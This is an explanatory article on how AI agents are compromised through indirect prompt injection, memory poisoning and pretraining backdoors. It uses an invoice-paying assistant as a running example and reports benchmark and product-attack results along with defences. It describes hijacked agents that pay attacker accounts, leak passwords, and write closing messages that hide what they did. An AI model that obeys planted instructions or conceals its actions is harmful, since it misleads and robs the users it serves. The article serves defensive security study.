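# Adversarial manipulation of AI agents through training data and persistent memory

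## What an AI agent consists of and where an outsider can alter it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that act on what it writes, for example by sending an email, running a command or transferring money. What the agent does at a given moment depends on the numbers inside the model, which were set during training, on any notes saved from earlier work that it can look up, and on the text in front of it, which often includes web pages, emails and files written by strangers. An outsider who tampers with any of these can change the agent's actions without stealing a password or breaking into a server. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, stress that the adversary can work through interfaces the operator exposes on purpose, such as a document, a memory entry or a training example, while the infrastructure stays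 intact.

Each place has its own kind of attack. Indirect prompt injection puts instructions into content the agent will read, so that the agent follows them. Memory poisoning causes the agent to store false or hostile content that influences later sessions. Training data poisoning adds content to a training set so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants.

### The loop

The controller is the language model that selects the agent's next action. It works from a context, which is all the text it can read at one moment: the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, results returned by tools, and any recalled memories. The controller then produces either a message to the user or a tool call. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, describes a tool call as structured output that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Software around the model, usually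 called the harness, runs the call and adds the result to the context. The controller reads the longer context and acts again, and this cycle repeats until the task ends. Each task or conversation is a session. The system discards the context when the session ends, but the agent may first save some information for later.

A little notation makes the dependencies explicit. Let θ stand for the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the controller responds to any text. Let x be the current input and m the memories recalled for this session. The controller draws each action a from a probability distribution, its policy:

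a ~ π(a | θ, x, m)

The sign ~ means "sampled from", so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs. The input x grows during a session as results come back. For memory, let Mₜ be everything in the store after session t, and τₜ the record of that session: the request, the actions, the results and the final reply. Then

mₜ = R(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)  (recall)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)  (saving)

The recall function R picks out the stored items that seem relevant to the new request. The update function U produces the new store from the old one and what happened in the session. This setup follows *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for poisoned agent memory in which the agent recalls once before each session and saves once after it. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes other designs, in which agents recall at intervals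 or at every step, or save while a task is still running.

The current input disappears when the session ends, except for whatever U carries into the store. In most agents, nothing in the loop changes the weights, θ, and only a developer's training run can alter them. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) considers agents whose behaviour feeds back into their weights during use, but this was not yet common when the paper appeared in May 2026.

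### How training sets the weights

In pretraining, the first stage, the model works through a very large corpus, mostly web text, predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually followed more probable. Few developers publish the details, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for an open model family. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The models then trained on another 100 billion tokens, selected to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then on long documents. For the larger model, with 32 billion weights, these stages took about 47 days and the rest of training took about nine.

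Those later stages are post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on examples. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines this as training on prompt-response pairs with the same next-token objective, so that the model learns to follow instructions. For an agent, the examples include recorded tool use.

Preference training uses comparisons instead of example answers. People, or sometimes other models, mark which of two responses is better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict those judgements, then trains the language model to score highly on it. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the weights using the preferred and rejected answers.

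In reinforcement learning more generally, the model attempts tasks, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. If a fixed rule can check the result, such as whether a calculation is right, the developer doesn't need human rankings. This variant, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, suits agents because many of their tasks end in a state that a rule can check.

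The stages draw on different suppliers, so who can interfere depends on the stage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists public web pages collected by a crawler, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It also mentions paid crowd workers who select preferred answers. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) adds material from users who send feedback or otherwise allow the company to use their data.

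### What the agent keeps between sessions

Persistent memory is information saved outside the weights and brought back into the context in later sessions. It takes several forms, and a single agent may combine them:

- saved facts, such as a user's preferences or a supplier's address;
- summaries of earlier conversations, which replace text too long to keep;
- notes files, which the agent or its user edits and which the harness may load at the start of every session;
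- records of past tasks, including what the agent tried, what failed and which procedure worked;
- searchable databases, which return the stored passages closest in meaning to the new request, or follow links between related entries.

Hu and colleagues also sort memories by purpose into three types. Factual memory holds knowledge about users and the world, and experiential memory helps the agent do a task better next time. Working memory manages information within the current task, so it outlives the session only if the agent saves it. A poisoned procedure in experiential memory can do broader damage than a poisoned fact, which misleads the agent about one thing, because the procedure can misdirect every task of the same type.

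*Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, describes memory outside a model's weights as usually readable and easy to update, while information inside the weights is harder to inspect and edit. This helps defenders, who can open a notes file and delete a line. But the update step seldom copies information unchanged. It often extracts, shortens or merges what it saves, and Yang and colleagues point out that this can turn something the agent merely read in an untrusted email into a stored preference or procedure.

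### What an attacker needs at each layer

A layer here means training, persistent memory or current input, the three places where an outsider can influence an agent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attackers by what they control. For generative AI it lists four capabilities: control of some training data, control of the model's weights, control of resources that the model will read while running, and the ability to send it queries. It does not list control of memory separately. An attacker normally reaches memory through the last two capabilities, by supplying content that the system itself then saves.

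Take an assistant that pays a company's invoices. It reads incoming mail, looks up the supplier, checks the amount and instructs the bank.

An attacker can alter the current input simply by placing text where the agent will look, such as in an email or on a web page. The text normally influences the agent only during that session. A popular page may affect many agents, but only those that read it. In the invoice case, the attacker hides text in a PDF instructing the assistant to send that payment to a different account, and the assistant follows the instruction.

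An attacker needs much the same access to alter memory, plus some luck or skill, because the agent has to save the planted content and later recall it. *MemPoison* (2026), an attack study, criticises earlier work for giving the attacker direct write access to the memory database, when real adversaries typically have only the dialogue interface. A separate benchmark with the same name, *MemPoison* (2026), lets its attacker use user messages, tool outputs and messages between agents, but not the weights, the operator's instructions or the database's internal interface. The attack affects the user whose memory is altered, or a whole organisation if its agents share a store. In this case, the assistant saves the attacker's account number as the supplier's new bank details and pays every later invoice from that supplier into it.

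Attacking the training layer requires the least contact with the victim and the most patience. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) studies an attacker who can only add text to the pretraining corpus and does not know the model's design, the rest of the data, or the later training, which is clean. The added text can make up at most 0.1% of the corpus, or 100 million tokens of the 100 billion used in the experiments. That is a lot for one person to write but not for a language model, and the researchers used one to write theirs. An attacker can also gain narrower access by contributing to a fine-tuning dataset or working as a rater who supplies preferences. A poisoned model exposes everyone who uses it, including customers of companies that build products on it, while poison in one company's private fine-tuning data affects only that company's version. In the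 invoice assistant's case, text published long before the model's training has taught it to substitute the attacker's account whenever an invoice carries a certain reference, at any company that uses the model.

The harm an attacker can do depends on the agent's tools. An attacker who alters an assistant that drafts payments must still get a fraudulent one past the clerk who approves them, but can take the money directly if the assistant can release payments without approval. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) treats this authority as a separate condition, since a hostile rule in an agent that cannot act may do nothing. The paper also lists places to tamper outside the three layers, including plugins, tool descriptions and the program files that load a model. Tampering with some of these is an ordinary software attack, which existing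 tools for checking software supply chains catch more easily than a behaviour planted in the weights.

Malicious content can also move from one layer to another. According to Matsuoka, a passing injection becomes a lasting implant once a memory, a summary or a startup file brings the same text back in later sessions. Developers also fine-tune agents on recordings of earlier runs, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks that tamper with the environment where those runs take place, so that poisoned recordings enter the training data. A web page the agent reads today could therefore influence a model that its developer trains next year. Tallam explains why it matters whether an attack reaches the weights: editing an agent's instructions changes what it reads, whereas changing the weights changes whatever interprets the instructions.

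### Backdoors, triggers and success rates

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. The policy π behaves like a normal agent's unless the context contains the trigger, in which case it produces the behaviour the attacker chose. The backdoored invoice assistant therefore passes any test whose invoices lack the reference. Triggers can look ordinary. Hu and colleagues compare a string of rare characters, which the attacker must get in front of the agent, with file paths containing a company's name, which the victim's own computer supplies. A backdoor can also sit in a stored memory instead of the weights, as a rule that applies only when the trigger appears. Matsuoka distinguishes the implant from the trigger because different people may supply them, months apart, and because deleting the email that set off the behaviour leaves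 the implant in place.

Researchers measure such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how successes are counted. In their pretraining study, Hu and colleagues run the agent 32 times on each prompt and count a success if at least one run contains the malicious command. Under that rule, an agent that misbehaved in 5% of runs, independently of one another, would score 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. They justify the rule by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This is fair for a command that takes over a computer. For diverted invoices, where each success steals one payment, the rate per attempt is more informative, and they report that as well.

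The success rate of a memory attack also depends on which sessions are counted. Yang and colleagues note that the usual rate covers only the session in which the poison arrives, and they add two measures for later sessions: the share of runs in which the attacker succeeds at least once, and the share of all tasks affected. If every run has ten later tasks and the attack works on exactly one of them, the first measure is 100% and the second is 10%.

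### Poisoning and honest mistakes

Training sets and memory stores contain many errors that nobody planted. The invoice assistant might misread a digit, save the wrong account number and pay a stranger for months. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such errors from their taxonomy, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues warn against counting every model error as a successful attack. They ask that the system has failed at something it was meant to achieve, and that an adversary could feasibly have caused the behaviour under stated assumptions about what that adversary can do.

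Whether an error is accidental or deliberate affects the defence more than the immediate damage. Unlike someone who makes a mistake, an attacker will change the wording to get past a filter. But a wrong account number looks the same in the store whoever put it there. Telling the two cases apart requires provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. Even a good record may lead only to an email whose sender could have been careless or dishonest.

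## Attacks through the agent's current input

An indirect prompt injection requires only that hostile text reach a place where the agent will look. Against the invoice assistant, it can go like this:

1. The attacker writes an instruction into a PDF invoice, perhaps in white type on a white page, and emails it to the company.
2. An employee asks the assistant to process the day's invoices, and the controller issues a tool call to open the attachment.
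3. The tool extracts all the text in the file, including the part no person would notice, and returns it. Every program involved has worked correctly.
4. The harness adds the result to the context, next to the operator's instructions and the employee's request.
5. The controller reads the whole context, treats the hidden sentence as an order, and calls the payment tool with the attacker's account number.
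6. The controller writes a closing message, which may mention only that the invoices have gone through.

The attacker doesn't need to target a particular victim. Anthropic points out in its September 2026 system card for the model Claude Fable 5.1 that one such email sent to a thousand inboxes threatens every agent that summarises it. The assistant already has the authority to pay, so Allahbakhsh and colleagues liken such attacks to the "confused deputy", an old security problem in which someone tricks a privileged program into misusing its authority.

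The agent's closing message matters because users often read nothing else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email instructs the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user sees an ordinary list and misses the deadline.

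Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in 2023, in *Not What You've Signed Up For*, and demonstrated it on products including Microsoft's Bing Chat. In a direct injection the user types the hostile instruction, while in an indirect one it is hidden in content the model reads. AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), measures indirect injection against agents that use tools. It has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated settings such as email and banking, and 629 security tests that combine those tasks with an attacker's goals. The benchmark scores both whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's. The two scores need to be read together, because an agent that refused to open any email would be secure but couldn't do the user's work.

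### Why the controller confuses instructions with data

Databases once had a similar problem. Programs pasted a visitor's text into a database command, so a visitor could insert a command of their own. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the text separately, so the database executes only the command and treats the text as plain values.

A language model has no such second channel, because its context is one sequence of tokens and the same weights process all of it, whoever wrote each part. Developers insert markers that show where the operator's text ends and a tool result begins, and they train the model to give the operator's text more weight. But the markers are tokens too, and the model learns only a tendency to respect them. The policy π(a | θ, x, m) can therefore still give a harmful action a nonzero probability when the words that favour it came from an email.

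Many documents contain instructions that the user wants the agent to follow, so a rule against obeying documents would not solve the problem. For example, a software project's notes list the commands that install it, and an invoice includes payment details. The controller has to determine whether the user would want each instruction followed, using a context that the attacker has partly written.

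Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attack attempts in a large competition into 27 strategies. The most successful one placed fake reasoning in a document, as if the agent had already thought the matter through. Others imitated the markers that separate parts of the context or invented earlier messages from the user. One template, which presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. This suggests a weakness in how models generally learn to follow instructions, rather than a defect in one company's product.

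### How often attacks succeed

In that competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave no sign of it. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but even Opus 4.5 was successfully attacked at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the per-attempt rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

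Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test, with stronger attacks, in which the success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The measured rate after a hundred is much lower, probably because the model fails quickly in some scenarios and resists in others however often the attacker tries.

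Later models are still vulnerable. *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, reports that an average of 19.6% of attack runs ended in compromise when a language model judged the outcome, and 15.4% under fixed rules. GPT-5's rate was 26.3%, higher than that of the newer GPT-5.4 (12.6%) or the smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%). In OpenAI's own August 2026 tests of GPT-5.6, summarised in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks had average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% per attempt across the model's three versions. Direct attacks on one version, Sol, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. The direct and indirect tests used different attacks, so the ratio between their success rates is only a rough guide to how much harder indirect attacks are to stop.

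The lowest rates come from Anthropic's tests on a fixed set of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan drew from its competitions. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the rate was 9.2% for the strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Fixed sets go out of date, however. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% for the model after fifteen attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. The September system card, which added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, reports 4.8% for the same model.

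Anthropic therefore also tests against attackers that improve with practice. Gray Swan's attack program, Shade, trains on the test scenarios, which gives it an advantage few real attackers would have. The table shows Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1. Professional testers developed the browser attacks in the last row against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without and with added safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without and with added safeguards |
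|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier version of Shade | 200 | 9.26%, 2.05% | 31 of 40, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87%, 12.80% | 38 of 40, 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07%, 0.07% | 2 of 14, 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64%, 0% | 10 of 110, 0 of 110 |

The 57% in the second row combines results from two models. When a filter for cybersecurity misuse flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1. The older model handled about 64% of the requests in that test, and every successful attack was against it. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. That is encouraging, but the filter had let these requests through, so they may have carried weaker attacks. The combined figure is the relevant one for customers because the product includes the filter.

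### Attacks on products in 2026

Security companies have also demonstrated attacks on agents that people use every day. Around the start of July 2026, LayerX published BioShocking, an attack in which a web page persuades the agent that it is in a game where its usual rules do not apply, much like the simulation template from the competition. PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords* reports that it worked in controlled tests on six AI browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension. The agents copied users' login details and sent them to the attacker. OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's patch reportedly failed, Perplexity declined to act, and the three smaller vendors did not respond.

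Notebookcheck describes demonstrations by the company Zenity. With Claude in Chrome, one prepared email and a request to summarise the inbox were enough for the attacker to obtain the contents of the user's Gmail and access to the whole Google Drive. With Comet, a calendar invitation led the agent to local files and an unlocked password manager. The demonstrations show that such attacks can work but don't measure how often they succeed.

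Another July attack on Claude's browser extension used a forged click rather than hostile text. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security found the extension would start any of nine built-in tasks after a click, without checking that a person had clicked. Any other extension in the same browser could forge the click and have Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. According to TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'*, Manifold found the vulnerable code unchanged across eight updates. Training the model to resist injections would not have helped, because the forged request looked exactly like a real one. This was an ordinary software flaw that the extension's developers could fix by checking that a person had clicked.

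### Training and screening

Developers can train a model to continue with the user's task when a document tells it to do something else. The choice of training seems to matter more than general ability. Dziemian and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Meta trained SecAlign-70B specifically to resist injections, but it was still among the open-weight models that the competition found generally less robust. Training can also make an agent too resistant, so that it ignores the installation notes its user asked it to follow.

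Screening adds a separate classifier that reads each tool result before the controller acts on it and flags text that resembles an injected instruction. In Anthropic's coding tests, this cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters. It did much less to stop a persistent attacker, who in tests with the stronger version of Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. Screening made no difference in the tests where the agent operated a computer through its screen.

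Anthropic doesn't give a false-alarm rate for these results, so an operator can't tell how much legitimate work the screen would interrupt. In the coding tests, the filter against cybersecurity misuse created a different problem by passing requests to a model that was easier to attack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Dziemian and colleagues warn that new attacks have easily bypassed defences whose reported attack success rate was once zero.

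### Separating the plan from the data

A different approach is to limit what the model can change if it is fooled. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents a system called CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second extracts values from the untrusted documents but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the operator's rules before every tool call.

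For the invoice assistant, the program might open each invoice, extract the supplier's name and the amount, look up the account number in the company's own register, and pay. A rule could forbid payments to any account number that came from an email. The hidden sentence in the PDF then reaches only the second model, which cannot add a step to the program or call the bank. It could still make that model return a false amount, so the company also needs a rule about amounts.

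On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The guarantees cover only what the rules cover, and someone has to write those rules. The design also works less well when the task itself depends on content the agent has yet to read. If a user says "do whatever this email asks", the first model cannot write the program without knowing the email's contents, and the email's author again decides what happens.

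### Limiting and confirming actions

Operators can also limit what the agent can do. In his August 2025 blog post *The Summer of Johann*, Willison returns to what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak secrets, and removing any one blocks the theft. The last is hard to remove completely, because an agent can send data out by requesting a web address that contains it, even if the request appears only to load an image. Removing access to outside content or private data is more dependable, but it often removes the reason for having the agent.

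OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a non-profit security organisation, recommends human checkpoints before irreversible steps and tighter caps on tool calls for agents that process untrusted content. It also recommends limiting how often anyone can query a model, because attackers need to experiment. At one try per minute, an attack that needs 10,000 tries would take about a week. OWASP notes that these limits lose their value if the attacker can practise on the same or a similar model elsewhere. The competition suggests this worry is realistic, since attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models.

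Confirmation takes the user's time and attention, and it helps only if the person can see what they are approving. A clerk asked to approve "pay today's invoices" can't see that an account number has changed, but would have a chance to catch it if the request showed the payee, the account and how it differs from the one last paid. The software that runs the tool call should produce this text, since a compromised controller might describe the payment misleadingly. Even then, asking is not always enough, as Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome worked in the mode where the assistant asks before acting.

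Software can make some of these decisions instead. Anthropic's "auto mode" screens tool results and uses a classifier to block dangerous tool calls. It was the added safeguard in the browser tests, where no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded. The testers had developed those attacks against an older model, so the result is only weak evidence that auto mode would stop an attacker who practises against it.

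### When the influence ends

The hostile text can affect every later action in a session, but its influence ends when the system discards the context. An operator who suspects an attack can therefore stop the session and revoke the agent's credentials. OWASP advises doing both from outside the agent, so that neither step depends on the agent's cooperation.

The document may still be in the inbox, however, and an agent that opens it in a new session faces the same attack. Ending the session also doesn't reverse a payment or retrieve a stolen file. If the agent saved something from the hostile text to memory before the session closed, the attacker can influence later sessions too.

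## How false memories are written, recalled and acted on

When the invoice assistant saves false bank details from an attacker's email, no money is lost until the supplier's next genuine invoice arrives, perhaps three weeks later. By then the email is no longer in the assistant's context, and the attacker has done nothing since sending it.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) breaks this kind of attack into three conditions, each corresponding to a part of the agent's loop. The system has to store the false memory (the update function U), a later request has to recall it (the recall function R), and the controller has to act on it (the policy π).

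### Three rates and their product

If any condition fails, the attack fails. The overall success rate is therefore a product, in which each rate counts only the cases that got through the stage before (the bar means "given that"):

P(success) = P(stored) × P(recalled | stored) × P(acted on | stored and recalled)

Suppose the attacker sends the email to 100 companies with similar assistants, and 80 of the assistants save the false account number. When the supplier's next invoice arrives, 60 of those 80 recall the number, and 30 of those 60 pay the attacker. The rates of saving, recall and payment are 80%, 75% and 50%, so the attack succeeds at 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 30% of the companies.

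That 30% covers one later invoice, but the false entry stays in the store. If each invoice carried an independent 37.5% chance of recall and payment (0.75 × 0.50), about 72 of the 100 companies would have paid the attacker at least once after five invoices. The total could never pass 80, because 20 assistants did not save the entry. The recall and payment rates determine how quickly the total approaches that limit.

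The formula works only if all three rates come from the same cases. Pulipaka and colleagues also measured recall and acting separately by planting false memories directly, so that they could test models that rarely store any. In conversations close to the planted topic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a storage rate of 72.0%. Multiplying this by the rates for directly planted memories, 91% for recall and 69% for acting, gives about 45%. For memories the model had stored itself, those two rates were 87.5% and 82.5%, so the true product was 52.0%. The model may store the more plausible false memories, which it is also more likely to act on.

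Labels also differ between studies. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses "attack success rate" to mean only how often false memories are stored, regardless of what the agent does afterwards.

### Four ways into the store

Some early attacks, such as AgentPoison (Chen and colleagues, 2024), planted backdoors in an agent's memory or knowledge base, which Dash and colleagues note required direct access to that memory. MINJA (Dong and colleagues, 2025) needed only ordinary queries, which led the agent to write the poisoned entries itself. According to Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, such injections can reinforce themselves as corrupted precedents accumulate. MINJA's attacker still had to converse with the agent. In most of the 2026 studies, the attacker only has to write something that the agent will later read, as in an indirect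 prompt injection.

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which an agent writes to its long-term memory, distinguished by what starts the write and what determines the saved content.

- Direct instruction: some text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent saves it as given.
- Standing policy: the operator's instructions tell the agent to save whatever seems important or useful, and the model decides which incoming material qualifies.
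- Compaction: when the context grows too long or the session ends, the model condenses what happened and the system saves the summary.
- Experience turned into procedure: after finishing a task, the agent writes up the steps as a reusable skill for similar tasks.

An attacker can dictate the stored words only by using a direct instruction. Through the other channels, the model generates the wording, so the attacker has to predict what it will save. But the planted text then needs no command that a filter could recognise.

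Nine weaknesses make these channels exploitable.

| Where the weakness lies | Weakness | Channels affected |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It does not reliably separate instructions from data | Direct instruction |
| Model | It loses track of which source a statement came from | Standing policy, compaction |
| Operator's instructions | The rule about what to save is vague | Standing policy |
| Operator's instructions | The rule for summarising does not distinguish trusted from untrusted sources | Compaction |
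| System | Nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and the store | All except procedures |
| System | Text from every source shares one context | All except procedures |
| System | An outsider can bring on compaction by supplying long text | Compaction |
| System | Nothing checks a new procedure before the agent saves it | Procedures |
| System | The agent treats each error-free run of a procedure as proof that its steps are right | Procedures |

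The nine weaknesses are not independent. Dash and colleagues describe the missing check on procedures as the same fault as the missing check on other entries, but list it separately because a procedure controls later actions directly. The last weakness makes an attack worse over time. If an agent revises its procedures after using them, it may add new steps that depend on the hostile one, which makes the hostile step harder to remove.

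### Six attacks and the MPBench results

From these weaknesses Dash and colleagues derive six classes of attack. Against the invoice assistant they would look like this:

- Explicit command: an email tells the assistant to remember a new account number for the supplier.
- Conditional command: a document tells it to save the number once the user gives some everyday reply, such as agreeing to a follow-up question.
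- Repetition before compaction: a long contract states the false account number several times in different words, so that the summary keeps it.
- Plausible fact: a letter mentions the new account as routine information and gives no instruction at all.
- False precedent: a file contains a log of an earlier payment to the attacker's account that supposedly went through without trouble.
- Poisoned procedure: the assistant completes a task that includes a hostile step, then saves the whole sequence as a skill.

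The MPBench benchmark has 3,240 attack cases in seven settings, including email, web browsing and calendars. In the first session of each case, the agent does a task that involves the hostile text. A language model acting as judge then checks the memory store for the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it. If the instruction is there, the agent gets a related request in a second session, and the judge decides whether the response reflects the instruction.

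Dash and colleagues tested two open-source personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. The table gives the storage rate, the share of stored entries that influenced the second session, and the product of the two, as percentages. OpenClaw does not create procedures of this kind, so the last attack does not apply to it.

| Attack | OpenClaw: stored × influential = both | Hermes: stored × influential = both |
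|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3 × 44.2 = 8.1 | 42.7 × 86.3 = 36.8 |
| Conditional command | 67.9 × 13.8 = 9.4 | 76.0 × 92.8 = 70.5 |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.1 × 11.3 = 5.1 | 85.2 × 69.9 = 59.5 |
| Plausible fact | 8.3 × 5.9 = 0.5 | 64.5 × 42.1 = 27.2 |
| False precedent | 31.7 × 11.7 = 3.7 | 73.3 × 35.5 = 26.0 |
| Poisoned procedure | n/a | 58.3 × 61.7 = 36.0 |

On average, attacks on Hermes succeeded at both stages about 43% of the time, and those on OpenClaw about 5%. Both agents used the same model, so the gap comes from the software around it. Hermes saves information more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session.

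Dash and colleagues sort the attacks by how visible they are in the incoming text, and conclude that the more visible ones work better on OpenClaw. The figures only partly support this. OpenClaw stored false precedents, which contain no command, more often than explicit commands. Hermes stored explicit commands less often than any other type. Conditional commands had the highest combined rate on both agents.

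The influence rate also combines recall and action in one measure. When a stored entry had no effect on OpenClaw, the agent may have read it and ignored it or never looked it up, and the benchmark can't be used to tell which happened. Results for a single model may not carry over to others. In the email, web and Slack cases, the researchers gave the agent the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted, so these cases did not test the route by which such text would normally arrive.

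### What "Hidden in Memory" measured

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the stages separately on six newer models. They built 700 pairs, each combining a document with a false memory to plant. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court filings, code and patents. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned how the assistant should talk to its user, for example an invented preference or belief. In the other 200, it concerned what an agent does with its tools, such as where it sends exported files. The attacker controlled only the document and could not see the model's weights, the operator's instructions or the existing memories.

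They used one template for every document and every false memory. To find it, one language model proposed templates and another explained the failures, over several rounds. They then chose the template that worked best against assistants not used in the search. To make recall more likely, they could also reword the false memory so that its embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, was as close as possible on average to the embeddings of questions the user might ask later.

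When the models controlled the memory tool, GPT-5.5 stored the false memories about conversation in 99.8% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 99.4%, DeepSeek V4-Pro in 96.2%, Kimi-K2.6 in 95.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 88.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. A case counted as stored only if a judge model found that the saved text kept the attacker's meaning.

False memories about tool use were harder to plant, with storage rates ranging from 6.5% for Sonnet 4.6 to 97.0% for GPT-5.4. Pulipaka and colleagues also state that Sonnet 4.6 stored 15 of the 200 cases. That count appears to include every case where any of several versions of the attack worked, whereas the 6.5% rate (13 cases) covers only the main version. By either count, Sonnet 4.6 was by far the most resistant model on these cases.

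The optimised template made a large difference. An older, simpler attack, which put the false memory in a made-up user review, succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 4.2% of the conversational cases. A developer who tested only that attack would have thought the model nearly safe. DeepSeek V4-Pro stored 79.0% of the false memories even with this simpler attack.

Storage also depended on the setup around the model. GPT-5.5's storage rate fell when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude's or Gemini's products. Using a separate program to decide what to save usually lowered the rates too. On the conversational cases, they fell to 75.0% for GPT-5.5 and 13.6% for Sonnet 4.6.

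To test whether the false memories were recalled and acted on, the researchers took 400 of them, half of each kind, and started new sessions without the original document. Half of the new requests were related to the planted topic and half were unrelated. For related requests, a separate model that selects memories recalled the false one 90% to 95% of the time in conversations and 94% to 98% in agent tasks. For unrelated requests, it did so 3% to 8% of the time in conversations and 13% to 18% in agent tasks.

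When the false memory was in context during a related request, it influenced 42% to 85% of conversations, depending on the model, and 60% to 89% of agent tasks. The paper's introduction describes the 60% to 89% range as the rate of recall, while its abstract describes it as the rate at which agents act on a memory after recalling it. The detailed results support the abstract, but only for related requests. For unrelated requests, agents acted on the planted memory 6% to 17% of the time.

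The combined results below are percentages for the five models with end-to-end figures, and they cover only related requests. Each result is the product of the rates for storing, recalling and acting on a false memory, in that order.

| Model | Conversations | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0 × 95.7 × 45.6 = 41.0 | 81.0 × 90.1 × 86.3 = 63.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 × 95.0 × 61.1 = 58.0 | 79.0 × 98.7 × 83.3 = 65.0 |
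| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0 × 87.5 × 82.5 = 52.0 | 3.0 × 100 × 100 = 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 × 96.7 × 83.1 = 73.9 | 65.0 × 96.9 × 95.2 = 60.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 99.0 × 94.9 × 73.4 = 69.0 | 83.0 × 97.6 × 81.5 = 66.0 |

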